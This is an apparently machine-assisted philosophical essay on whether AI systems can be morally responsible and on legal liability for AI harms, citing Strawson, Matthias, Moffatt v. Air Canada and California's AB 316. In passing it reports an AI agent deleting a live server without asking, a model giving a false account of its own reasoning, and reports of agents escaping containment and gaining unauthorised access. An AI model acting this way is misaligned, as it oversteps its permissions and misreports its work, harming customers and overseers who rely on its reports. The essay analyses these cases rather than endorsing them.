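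Specifying the sense of "responsible" doesn't end every dispute, because the captain in Hart's story is also *morally* responsible for many deaths. On Johnson's account, a person is typically to blame for a harm if she could understand and control her behaviour, did something she wasn't supposed to do, and so caused the harm. A night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and lets in a burglar meets all three conditions. The AI pilot failed at its task and helped cause a death, so whether it is to blame depends mainly on its capacity to understand and control its behaviour.

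### Character, judgment and regard

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, and David Shoemaker distinguishes three. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses who she is. She is *answerable* for it if others can ask her for her reasons, and *accountable* for it if it makes her an appropriate target of blame or sanctions. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argues that T. M. Scanlon's theory confuses the first two and ignores the importance of the third. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties attributability to a person's character, answerability to her judgment, and accountability to her regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one way but not another. For example, a psychopath's cruelty may express his character even if he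 can't see why anyone's feelings should matter to him.

A language model has something like character traits. If a chatbot flatters its users in thousands of conversations, calling it a flatterer describes it fairly and helps predict its behavior. But a one-line instruction can turn the same model into a harsh critic, while a human flatterer told to be harsh usually finds it hard. It is uncertain whether any of a model's traits go deep enough to count as character. Researchers can measure how well the traits persist when instructions change, but people would still have to decide how much persistence character requires.

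A model can also give reasons when asked and withdraw a claim when someone objects, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had done an addition by carrying the 1 when it had used a different method. Fenoglio reviews more encouraging experiments, in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked. Other experiments found only a limited and highly unreliable awareness of internal states. Present models have no place among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and Fenoglio thinks that without one, even a reliable report would not make a model answerable.

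A model's choices can depend on whether they would hurt someone. If regard requires only that, a model can have some. If it requires caring what happens to people, nobody has shown that a model has any or knows how to show that it has none.

### Control and knowledge

Porter and colleagues mention several common reasons for denying that AI systems are moral agents, such as a lack of sentience or understanding, but rely on their own reason, that these systems "cannot choose not to act as they do".

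Showing that an AI system couldn't have done otherwise may not be enough to show that it isn't responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do something, and can interfere with Jones's deliberations to make sure he does it. Black never has to, because Jones does it for his own reasons. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could know what Jones was going to do. If earlier events had settled it, an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones was responsible, and if they hadn't, perhaps Jones could have done otherwise.

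Porter and colleagues may instead mean that an AI system doesn't choose at all. They would then need an account of choosing that applies to people but not to the system.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person controls what she does if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons, even if she couldn't have done otherwise. The process must allow her to recognise a sensible range of reasons, including some moral ones, and in at least some situations a good reason to act differently would have to lead her to do so. Someone with an overwhelming compulsion lacks this control, because no reason would stop her.

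Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use a related definition, by which a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving an agent like Kiro the same faulty server many times and changing only whether customers are using it. If the agent deletes the server when it is idle and asks for permission when customers are using it, it tracks that reason. Baum and colleagues add that a system can track the reasons closest to its action and miss more distant ones. For example, a self-driving car may brake and merge well but take no account of its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

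Present models pass some tests of this kind and fail others, so they have some control in this sense, and how much is an empirical question. It is less clear that the process is their own. Fischer and Ravizza think that a person makes it her own partly by coming to see herself as a fair target of others' reactions. A model can write that it sees itself this way, but that is poor evidence that it does, since its training text is full of people saying the same about themselves. Its developers also shaped its dispositions deliberately, and many people doubt that someone is fully responsible for acting on desires instilled by brainwashing. But parents shape their children deliberately too, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain how training differs from upbringing.

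Blame usually requires knowledge as well as control. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect probably isn't to blame for it. A model can have the relevant information and not use it. It may answer correctly, when asked, that deleting a live server cuts off its customers, and then delete one without considering this. A person who did the same would be negligent, because she knew better and could have thought about it. An experimenter could partly test whether a model could have thought about it by checking whether it usually does so without a reminder.

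### Resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson started from how people feel about the way others treat them. You will probably resent someone much less for injuring you by accident than for doing it out of contempt, even if it hurts just as much. Strawson thought that holding people responsible is largely a matter of responding to their good or ill will in this way.

Strawson described two kinds of reason for dropping resentment. In the first, as the Open University explains, we excuse the action but not the person, because she slipped, for example, or didn't know anyone was there. In some cases of the second, we take "the objective attitude" to the person and see him as someone to manage or treat rather than argue with. An engineer normally takes this attitude to an AI agent that has just deleted a server. She changes its permissions but doesn't feel wronged. Strawson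 and others found the attitude bleak. Tamler Sommers argues in *The Objective Attitude* that it is less bleak than they supposed, so an engineer who takes it to her AI agent needn't be callous.

Some users get angry with chatbots, but that doesn't show that the anger is fitting. Shoemaker (2017) discusses Fischer and Ravizza's objection to Strawson that a society would be making a mistake if it didn't hold women responsible for anything, or if it held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. So being responsible can't just consist in being held responsible by others. For the same reason, a survey finding that most people blame chatbots wouldn't show that chatbots are blameworthy, any more than Turing's poll could show that they think.

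On Strawson's view, resentment of a chatbot is fitting only if the chatbot has good or ill will towards someone. Present models can write contemptuous sentences, and may have internal states that lead them to help or harm a user. It is uncertain whether any such state amounts to ill will, and many people would say it doesn't unless the model also feels something.

### Can something that feels nothing be to blame?

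Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that responsibility requires the ability to feel. She compares algorithms with philosophers' zombies, which act as people do but experience nothing. She argues that one has to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it on someone. An algorithm can list "avoid causing pain" among its values and give it a weight, but she holds that a thing that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. She concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable.

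One objection to Véliz is that people born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to hit someone. She can reply that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief and humiliation, and can work out from these why hitting is wrong. Her argument requires only that a creature with *no* feelings would not understand the point of morality.

That claim is plausible if understanding means knowing what pain is like, because Z, the imaginary chatbot that passes every test and experiences nothing, doesn't know that. But Z would treat the fact that something hurts as a reason not to do it, in old cases and new ones, and could explain why to a child. Véliz's opponent can say that this is enough moral understanding for blame. The two agree about everything Z does and lacks. Even if they use different words for the two kinds of understanding, they will still disagree about whether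 Z deserves blame for telling a lie that gets someone killed, so their dispute isn't about the word "understand".

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) relied on suffering in a different way. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. Sparrow argued that we could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer. People could switch the machine off or take it apart, but that wouldn't punish it.

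Even if the machine can't be punished, it doesn't follow directly that it isn't responsible. A murderer who dies a minute after his victim can't be punished, but he is still responsible for the murder. Sparrow could answer that the murderer, unlike the weapon, was the kind of being that people can punish.

His argument also depends on what punishment is for. In 1930, Moritz Schlick held that punishment has nothing to do with retaliation for the past, and that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward to change future conduct. J. J. C. Smart thought that calling someone responsible for an act means that he would have refrained if given a motive to. An AI agent that stops deleting servers when its instructions mention an audit may come close to meeting Smart's condition, if an instruction can be a motive. Engineers can change its conduct by training it further, whether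 or not it suffers.

R. Jay Wallace objects that an approach like Smart's leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, which look back at what a particular person did. A concern with good results might even justify treating an innocent person as guilty. If Wallace is right, changing a model's behaviour isn't enough to make it a proper object of blame. But a follower of Smart and a follower of Sparrow can agree that a model doesn't suffer and that training changes it. They disagree about the purpose of punishment, and that disagreement doesn't depend on AI.

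### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they don't commit themselves to anything:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something *to it*, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
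4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't take their outputs as their own.
5. So language models aren't morally responsible.

A thermometer illustrates the second step. Its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. A wrong reading is a malfunction, whereas a person who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet also contrasts a man who deliberately deceives someone, and so commits himself to a course of action, with a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure.

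The title refers to how a program picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

T is a setting called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose an agent has found a faulty server, and its next word can only be "ask", with a score of 4, or "delete", with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, it has an 88 per cent chance of writing "ask" and a 12 per cent chance of writing "delete". At a temperature of 2, the chances are 73 and 27 per cent. The program then picks a word at random using these probabilities, so the same agent may make a different choice in the same situation.

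Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, and adding one to a thermostat wouldn't make the thermostat free. But a process that includes a random draw may still involve a choice, and Keshet doesn't deny this. If the agent learns that customers are using the server, the score for "ask" might rise to 9, and the chance of it writing "delete" would then fall to about 1 in 1,100. The draw would be as random as before, but its odds would depend on a good reason to ask. Much of the remaining randomness may affect only the wording, such as whether the agent writes "Shall I delete it?" or "May I delete it?"

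Keshet mentions that developers can remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. The agent would then ask every time. If chance were what stopped a model from choosing, this would remove the obstacle, but Keshet's conclusion would be the same. His argument therefore depends on the fourth step, not on sampling.

If chance ruled out choice, that would be a problem for human choice too, because the signals between human nerve cells are partly random. It would be especially a problem for philosophers like Robert Kane, who thinks that free will requires some choices that earlier events don't settle. In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley and is torn between stopping and going on. Nothing fixes in advance what she will do, but she has reasons for both and is trying to do both, so Kane thinks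 that either act would be her own. His critics say that if nothing settled it, what she did was just luck.

Determinism doesn't obviously make people responsible either. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, everything people do follows from natural laws and events long before their birth, neither of which they control. Compatibilists disagree, and think a person can act freely if her acts have the right sort of causes. Keshet says his account is consistent with theirs. If so, he can't count either chance or its absence against a model, and has to show that its outputs have the wrong sort of causes.

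His reason is that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern the outputs. But a model could have learned from correlations in text which considerations count against deleting a server, and its internal computations could weigh them. The experiment with the faulty server was meant to test whether they do. He also says that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of pretraining, but in much of the later training a model samples its own answers and developers adjust its weights according to how good those answers were.

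Keshet's point about commitment is better. He describes a model that says people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another conversation, and cannot reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but someone who breaks a promise can later remember making it and feel bound to make up for it. A bare model carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so it can't remember what it promised. This is a real lack, but an agent that keeps notes may not share it. Such an agent could look up its promises in a file, and researchers could check whether it keeps them when that is inconvenient.

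Keshet would probably not accept this as commitment, since he says that behaving in the right way doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. The argument then depends on whether the promises mean anything to the agent, which looks like a question about experience.

### Dogs and companies

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid such questions in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They hold that something without a mind can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state by itself, can change the rules by which it does so, and causes moral good or evil through its actions. They give the example of dogs that find missing people. The people rescued may be very grateful, but for the dog it is a game, and nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. They say an artificial agent can likewise be *accountable* without being responsible.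 People can monitor it, modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it.

Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" differently from Véliz, who says that algorithms aren't accountable. They mean that an agent is the source of some good or evil and that people may have to correct it, while she means that it could properly answer for what it did. Both sides can agree that somebody should modify a dangerous program and that the program can't feel guilty. They differ over whether to call it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders's usage may be practical because it directs attention to the program that did the damage, but people who hear that a program is accountable may stop looking for anyone else who is responsible.

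In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems to companies, courts and states. These organizations aren't human beings and probably have no experiences of their own, yet people hold them responsible. List tentatively argues that an AI system could qualify as a responsible agent under similar conditions. He and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that, to be responsible, a group must face a morally significant choice, be able to form judgments about what is right, and have control over what it does.

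List and Pettit don't treat a group's judgments as just those of its members, and a small vote shows why. Suppose three directors agree to recall a toaster if it is dangerous and a repair is available. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks the toaster is dangerous but there is no repair. The third thinks there is a repair but the toaster isn't dangerous. Two directors therefore think it is dangerous, and two think there is a repair. If the company goes by these two majority views, it will recall the toaster, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

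Porter and colleagues also accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but they trace this responsibility to the institution's human members, who can choose what they do. An AI system has no such members. The vote is a reason to doubt that every company decision matches what most of its members think, but it doesn't show that the company could judge anything without them. Every opinion that went into the recall belonged to a person who knows what a burn feels like. If the company gets it wrong, those people can feel ashamed, and a fine will cost somebody money. Someone who thinks these facts are why it makes sense to blame companies won't be persuaded to blame a language model.

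List's comparison is a better answer to people who say that only a single conscious individual could be responsible. They have to explain why they blame companies, or admit that they don't really mean the blame. List doesn't claim that present models meet his conditions. He recommends allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to function as moral agents, or if someone else has accepted liability.

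### Deserving blame

Anna and Ben can return to the crewless ship and agree to stop saying "responsible", "accountable" and "to blame". They may still disagree about whether the pilot would have turned if its sensors had shown people on deck, whether any of its states were about those people, or whether it feels anything. These are disagreements about the pilot. If they agree about all of them, and about what the law says and what the owner should repair, they may still disagree because Anna may think that the pilot *deserves* to be worse off for what it did, even if that would do nobody any good.

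It is hard to put this in other words. She could say that resenting the pilot would be fitting, or that letting it off would be unjust, but "fitting" and "unjust" seem to mean much the same here as "deserved". She could say that people ought to make the pilot worse off because of what it did. That replaces "deserved" with "ought", which is one of Chalmers's candidates for a bedrock concept. Schlick's account avoids moral words by talking only about which treatment would change future conduct. But it also leaves out desert, because someone can agree that punishing a man would improve his behaviour and still ask whether he deserves it.

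On the method of elimination, a dispute that nobody can restate without the disputed word is normally verbal, unless the word expresses a bedrock concept. Chalmers suggests that moral responsibility is such a concept for some parties to the free will debate, including Smart and Derk Pereboom. For others, such as Fischer and van Inwagen, he thinks the debate rests at least partly on what a person could have done. So when Anna and Ben can't restate their dispute without "deserve", that doesn't show that they are only arguing about the word, or that they share a concept of desert.

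Pereboom doesn't believe that anyone deserves blame, but he would keep some practices of blame to protect victims, repair relationships and improve people's conduct. He and a believer in desert could treat an offender differently once there was nobody left to protect and nothing to repair. If Anna would want the pilot to suffer in that case and Ben wouldn't, they have a moral disagreement. If neither would, because both think that the pilot can't suffer and that trying to make it suffer would be pointless, it is hard to see what Anna's claim about desert adds. Most people who argue about present language models are probably in that position.

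### If it doesn't reason, is it off the hook?

In three of Hart's senses, a thing can be responsible without reasoning. A winter storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, a machine can have a task without reasoning about it, and a legislature could make almost anything liable. People often infer "it can't be responsible" from "it doesn't really reason", but that inference is wrong for these three senses.

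Hart's fourth sense does require an ability to reason. A model that couldn't reach sensible conclusions in new cases couldn't respond properly to reasons for acting differently, so it would lack the control that Fischer and Ravizza describe. But anyone who denies that models can reach such conclusions should expect them to fail in new cases, and in many subjects those failures haven't occurred. It matters less for control whether the model follows a general rule, or whether it takes its premises to support its conclusions in some sense that nobody can define. If an agent reliably leaves a server alone when customers are using it, its owner can say that the agent responds to that reason, however it does so.

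A person can also be to blame for an act without having reasoned about it. The bank guard never thought about the door, but he is to blame because he could have and should have. So showing that nothing in Kiro considered the customers before the command went out wouldn't excuse it. Someone defending Kiro would have to show that it *couldn't* have considered them, or that considering them wouldn't have been enough to make blaming it appropriate.

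Being able to reason isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. A bright six-year-old can work out how to start her mother's car, but if she drove it into a wall, few people would blame her the way they would blame an adult. This may be because she lacks moral understanding, self-control or knowledge of how cars can hurt people. A model that solved every logic puzzle could also lack any of these, or have them without feeling anything.

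The step is safe for one sense of reasoning. If reasoning means making claims that others can ask one to defend, as in Brandom's account, then something that can't reason can't be answerable. But Ben couldn't use this to argue against Anna, because she would have to accept that the pilot isn't answerable before she could accept that it doesn't reason.

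## Who answers when an AI system does harm

If the AI pilot of a crewless ship kills people, nobody can sue it, and switching it off won't compensate the families. They will seek compensation from a person or a company instead. Some philosophers think that certain machines may create a "responsibility gap", in which someone seems to be to blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame.

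### The executive on the 34th floor

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines between users and manufacturers. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, so the user controls it as long as it does that and loses control when it does something else.

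Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns. It tries out different ways of serving an office building and adjusts its own settings according to how long people wait. One day it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The argument that nobody is responsible goes like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
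2. Nobody in the building told the elevator to stay away from the 34th floor.
3. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its settings since leaving the factory.
4. The delay wasn't a defect either. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, even if its manufacturer can prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum.
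5. So no person is responsible for the delay.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. John Danaher restates this dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, but thinks people should welcome some of the gaps.

The five steps don't quite establish a gap, because some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. The executive's half-hour may be bad luck of the same kind. *Instrumental Robots* completes the argument by adding that the machine can't be responsible, because it isn't a moral agent, and that it seems someone *ought* to be. The second claim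 is easier to believe about an autonomous weapon that does what would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

The first step is also questionable. Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can at least predict how often their machines will go wrong. He answers that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, no particular elevator is guaranteed to do so. But people often blame someone who knew only the odds. A caterer who knows that one oyster in fifty is bad can't predict which guest will fall ill, but he is still to blame if he serves the oysters without a warning. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without describing the dangers, but he calls this "a different point", even though the missing warning is the main reason to blame the caterer.

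Unlike the elevator, most chatbots have weights that their developers fix before release. The developers still can't predict each answer, since users can type almost anything and nobody can tell from the weights what a chatbot will say. So Matthias's worry about prediction applies to chatbots too, though for a different reason.

Matthias says that whether artificial intelligence is "real" intelligence doesn't matter to his argument, because the responsibility gap concerns the people who make and use the machine. He is right that the manufacturer would have been no better able to predict the delay if the elevator had truly reasoned. But it does matter whether the elevator itself could be to blame, because if it could, there would be no gap. The executive would still bear the loss, because the elevator has no money to pay compensation.

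### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap, arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. *Find the Gap* quotes his explanation that people very often hold others to account because they want the future to be better than the past and want to help others learn from their mistakes. The paper builds on this by arguing that although an autonomous system isn't a moral agent, its human designers and users can understand moral reasons, so people should demand answers from them and try to make them more responsible in future.

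This seems a good way to deal with the elevator. The executive can complain to the manufacturer, whose engineers can make sure nobody waits more than ten minutes again, whether or not they deserved blame for the first delay. But someone who wants to know who *deserves* blame for an autonomous weapon's killings will say that Tigard has answered a different question, as Smart's critics said of his account of responsibility. This critic and Tigard might agree that no engineer deserves punishment and that the engineers should explain what happened and prevent it from happening again. They would then disagree only about whether to call the situation a responsibility gap, unless the critic also thinks it is bad in itself for a killing to leave nobody who deserves punishment.

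*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* makes a similar observation about the whole debate. Some participants, including Robert Sparrow, are mainly concerned with deserved punishment, while others are concerned with an obligation to explain and justify what was done. There could be a responsibility gap of one kind without the other, so both sides need to say what they think is missing before they argue about whether a gap exists.

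Others reply that the ordinary idea of responsibility never required control over every step. A woman who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground doesn't choose which child it will knock over, but we still blame her. This reply works when somebody took a careless risk, but it doesn't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care, or settle who should answer when a hundred people each made a small contribution. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Mark Coeckelbergh notes that current legal systems treat technology as "a-responsible", neither responsible nor irresponsible, and so leave responsibility with human beings. He adds that this leaves open which human beings are responsible and whether they can always bear that responsibility.

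### Answering for an agent

Baum and colleagues propose that the person who puts an agent to work, whom they call the principal, should answer for what it does even if she is not at fault. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her letters. It deals with dozens of items an hour, drafting routine replies and turning down minor requests. Checking every item would leave her little reason to use the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could miss an important one.

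A person who oversees an AI agent should do most of that work before the agent starts, by writing down the rules and values it must follow and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she should read its records and improve the rules. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, she owes her colleagues an explanation because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand, whether or not she used it well. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability".

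They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. She may never have written that unpublished results were confidential, or the software may have weakened her rule in translation. The agent may have broken a rule that reached it intact, or she may have missed a similar slip in its records from the week before. Different people could have prevented these failures, so finding out which one occurred helps to decide what to fix and whom else to ask.

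The proposal would close a gap in answerability, because someone would always owe an explanation. It wouldn't close a gap in deserved blame, and Baum and colleagues don't offer it as a theory of guilt. The professor can say which rules she wrote and why, but perhaps not why the agent ignored one of them. Two professors could also write identical rules and have only one agent leak, and then only one of them would have a leak to explain, though she was no more careless than the other. The paper discusses this moral luck and the danger that principals will have only an illusion of control.

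Mark Burgess would sometimes assign responsibility to the agent as well. His *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to reports that AI agents had escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. He starts from the principle that whoever receives something and could refuse it is responsible for accepting it. When a language model recommends a command and the surrounding software runs it, he holds that software responsible for running it, because "It doesn't have to." He thinks people could treat an agent first as an artifact, later as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual, especially when nobody can trace its decision to a particular person.

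Yet Burgess also says that an agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it. If so, calling the agent responsible may not change what the owner has to pay or explain, though it could still help engineers find the component that should have rejected the command. But software that "doesn't have to" run a command may just lack the code to block it, and whoever left that code out had a choice in a much fuller sense.

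### What Air Canada argued

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and a chatbot there said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and later asked for a partial refund. The airline refused, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

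In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal reports that the airline denied it could be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The airline didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of what the airline's position implied, but it became famous as something Air Canada had said. A California legislative committee later repeated a BBC report that attributed it to the airline.

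To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on that information was reasonable and cost Moffatt money. Rivers found all of this. He saw no reason a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

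These findings concern an airline and its customer. Rivers didn't investigate whether the chatbot understood anything, and he noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. He called it "just a part of Air Canada's website" and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. So the ruling would have been the same if the chatbot had reasoned well and still got the fare wrong.

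It would not have helped Air Canada much if the chatbot had been a person, either, because companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The airline offered no reason for an exception. Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided the case, but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

### A defence that California has ruled out

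California has barred the type of argument Air Canada made by statute. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section doesn't deny that AI systems act autonomously. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it covers highly autonomous systems. It sets a rule about what defendants may argue, which would stay the same even if scientists proved that some AI systems have free will. The law firm Baker Botts explains the law as a consequence of an old IBM maxim that computers can't be accountable, so people must be. That may be why some legislators voted for it, but the section doesn't state that premise, and the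 rule doesn't depend on it.

In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of the bill's author, Maggy Krell, quotes her as saying that AI "has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". Taken literally, this attributes the act to the AI, and she evidently had no objection to doing so. Her law bars a company from arguing that it shouldn't pay because the AI did it. Her statement and the law are consistent, because a machine can cause harm while its maker is liable for it.

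It is less clear how much the law changes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have used the defence successfully. A supporting letter from the University of San Diego (2025) says the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. The opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, said they understood the bill's purpose but feared that courts would also exclude evidence about whether a harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault. The version the committee analysed in June 2025 didn't mention such evidence, but the final text expressly allows it.

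That exception matters for the responsibility gap. If the executive on the 34th floor sued in California, the elevator's manufacturer couldn't argue that the elevator acted by itself. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that a learning elevator would leave someone there for half an hour, which is Matthias's third step. It could also blame the building's owner for installing the elevator badly. The executive would still have to prove the other parts of his case, such as carelessness. So the law stops people from blaming the machine but doesn't ensure that anyone will have to pay.

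### Persons and authors

Some American states have gone further and barred AI systems from legal personhood. Under a 2022 Idaho law, the state may not grant personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. This is plainly a rule rather than a claim about minds. The legislature can't have meant that a dog and a stone lack the same mental abilities, and the law would be just as valid if a future AI system turned out to feel pain. It is evidence that nobody in Idaho can collect damages from an AI system, but it is a mistake to quote it as evidence that AI systems have no minds.

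Rules about authorship look more like statements of fact. After a few researchers named ChatGPT as a co-author, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gave much the same reason. Both ask the human authors to answer for everything in the paper, including the parts a chatbot wrote.

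"Can't take responsibility" could mean several things. A chatbot can answer a referee's question about a paper and correct a mistake when someone points it out. But it can't sign a declaration of interests that binds it, or lose its job for inventing data. Those limits are facts about its standing, in Brandom's sense. The editors' rule makes sense without any theory of reasoning, because a reader who suspects fraud needs to know whom to write to. The rule is a poor argument that a chatbot didn't work out the main result, since journals also refuse authorship to people who contributed ideas but won't vouch for the paper.

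### Two ways to move the blame

Experiments give some idea of how people divide blame when a machine is involved. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) had 347 people read about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new kind of fertilizer, and varied the system's abilities between participants. People were willing to blame the system, and blamed it more if they thought it knew about the risk. Whether they thought so depended on how capable the story made it sound. The results also suggested that people shifted some of the blame from the human user to the system when the system was more sophisticated.

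If that result holds outside the laboratory, users can shift some blame away from themselves by pointing to a sophisticated machine. But Kneer and Stuart varied what the system in the story could do, so participants may have thought the user had better reason to trust the more capable system. To test whether words alone shift blame, an experiment would have to describe the same abilities in different words.

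In another study, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) compared human and AI agents doing the same work in bail decisions. Participants blamed the two about equally for the same act and held them about equally responsible for causing it. But they gave the human more responsibility for present and future duties. So people who blame an AI system don't necessarily think it takes over the duties of the person it replaced. That is compatible with California's law, and a company that wants to escape its duties by blaming its AI would need the public to believe that the AI takes over those duties too.

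Blame can also shift towards people. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. This might benefit carmakers, since the driver would attract attention that the car's designers also deserved.

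Saying "The AI did it" can therefore protect the people who made or used a system. AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions behind its training, permissions and release. Saying "It is only a tool" can protect people too. It sounds like an admission that a person is responsible, but it tends to put the responsibility on whoever is using the tool. Burgess notes that customers commonly accept terms under which they use software at their own risk, often without much thought. Someone who then says that an AI agent is only a tool may be telling a customer that she must pay for the damage.

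One can check whether either sentence changes anyone's duties by listing what each person involved would have to pay, explain, repair or stop doing if everyone accepted it, and then if everyone rejected it. If the two lists are the same, the sentence changes nobody's duties, though it may still describe the cause correctly. If they differ, the parties should argue about the duties directly, for instance about who could have prevented the harm most easily and who profited from taking the risk. This works even in a metalinguistic negotiation over the word "responsible", because the lists show what each party would gain.

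In the dispute over Kiro, for example, Amazon both made the AI tool and employed the engineers who used it. Amazon owed its cloud customers the same refunds, if any, whether the outage was "user error" or the agent's doing. But if Kiro deleted things too readily, Amazon had to fix Kiro as well as the permissions, and perhaps warn the other companies that used it.
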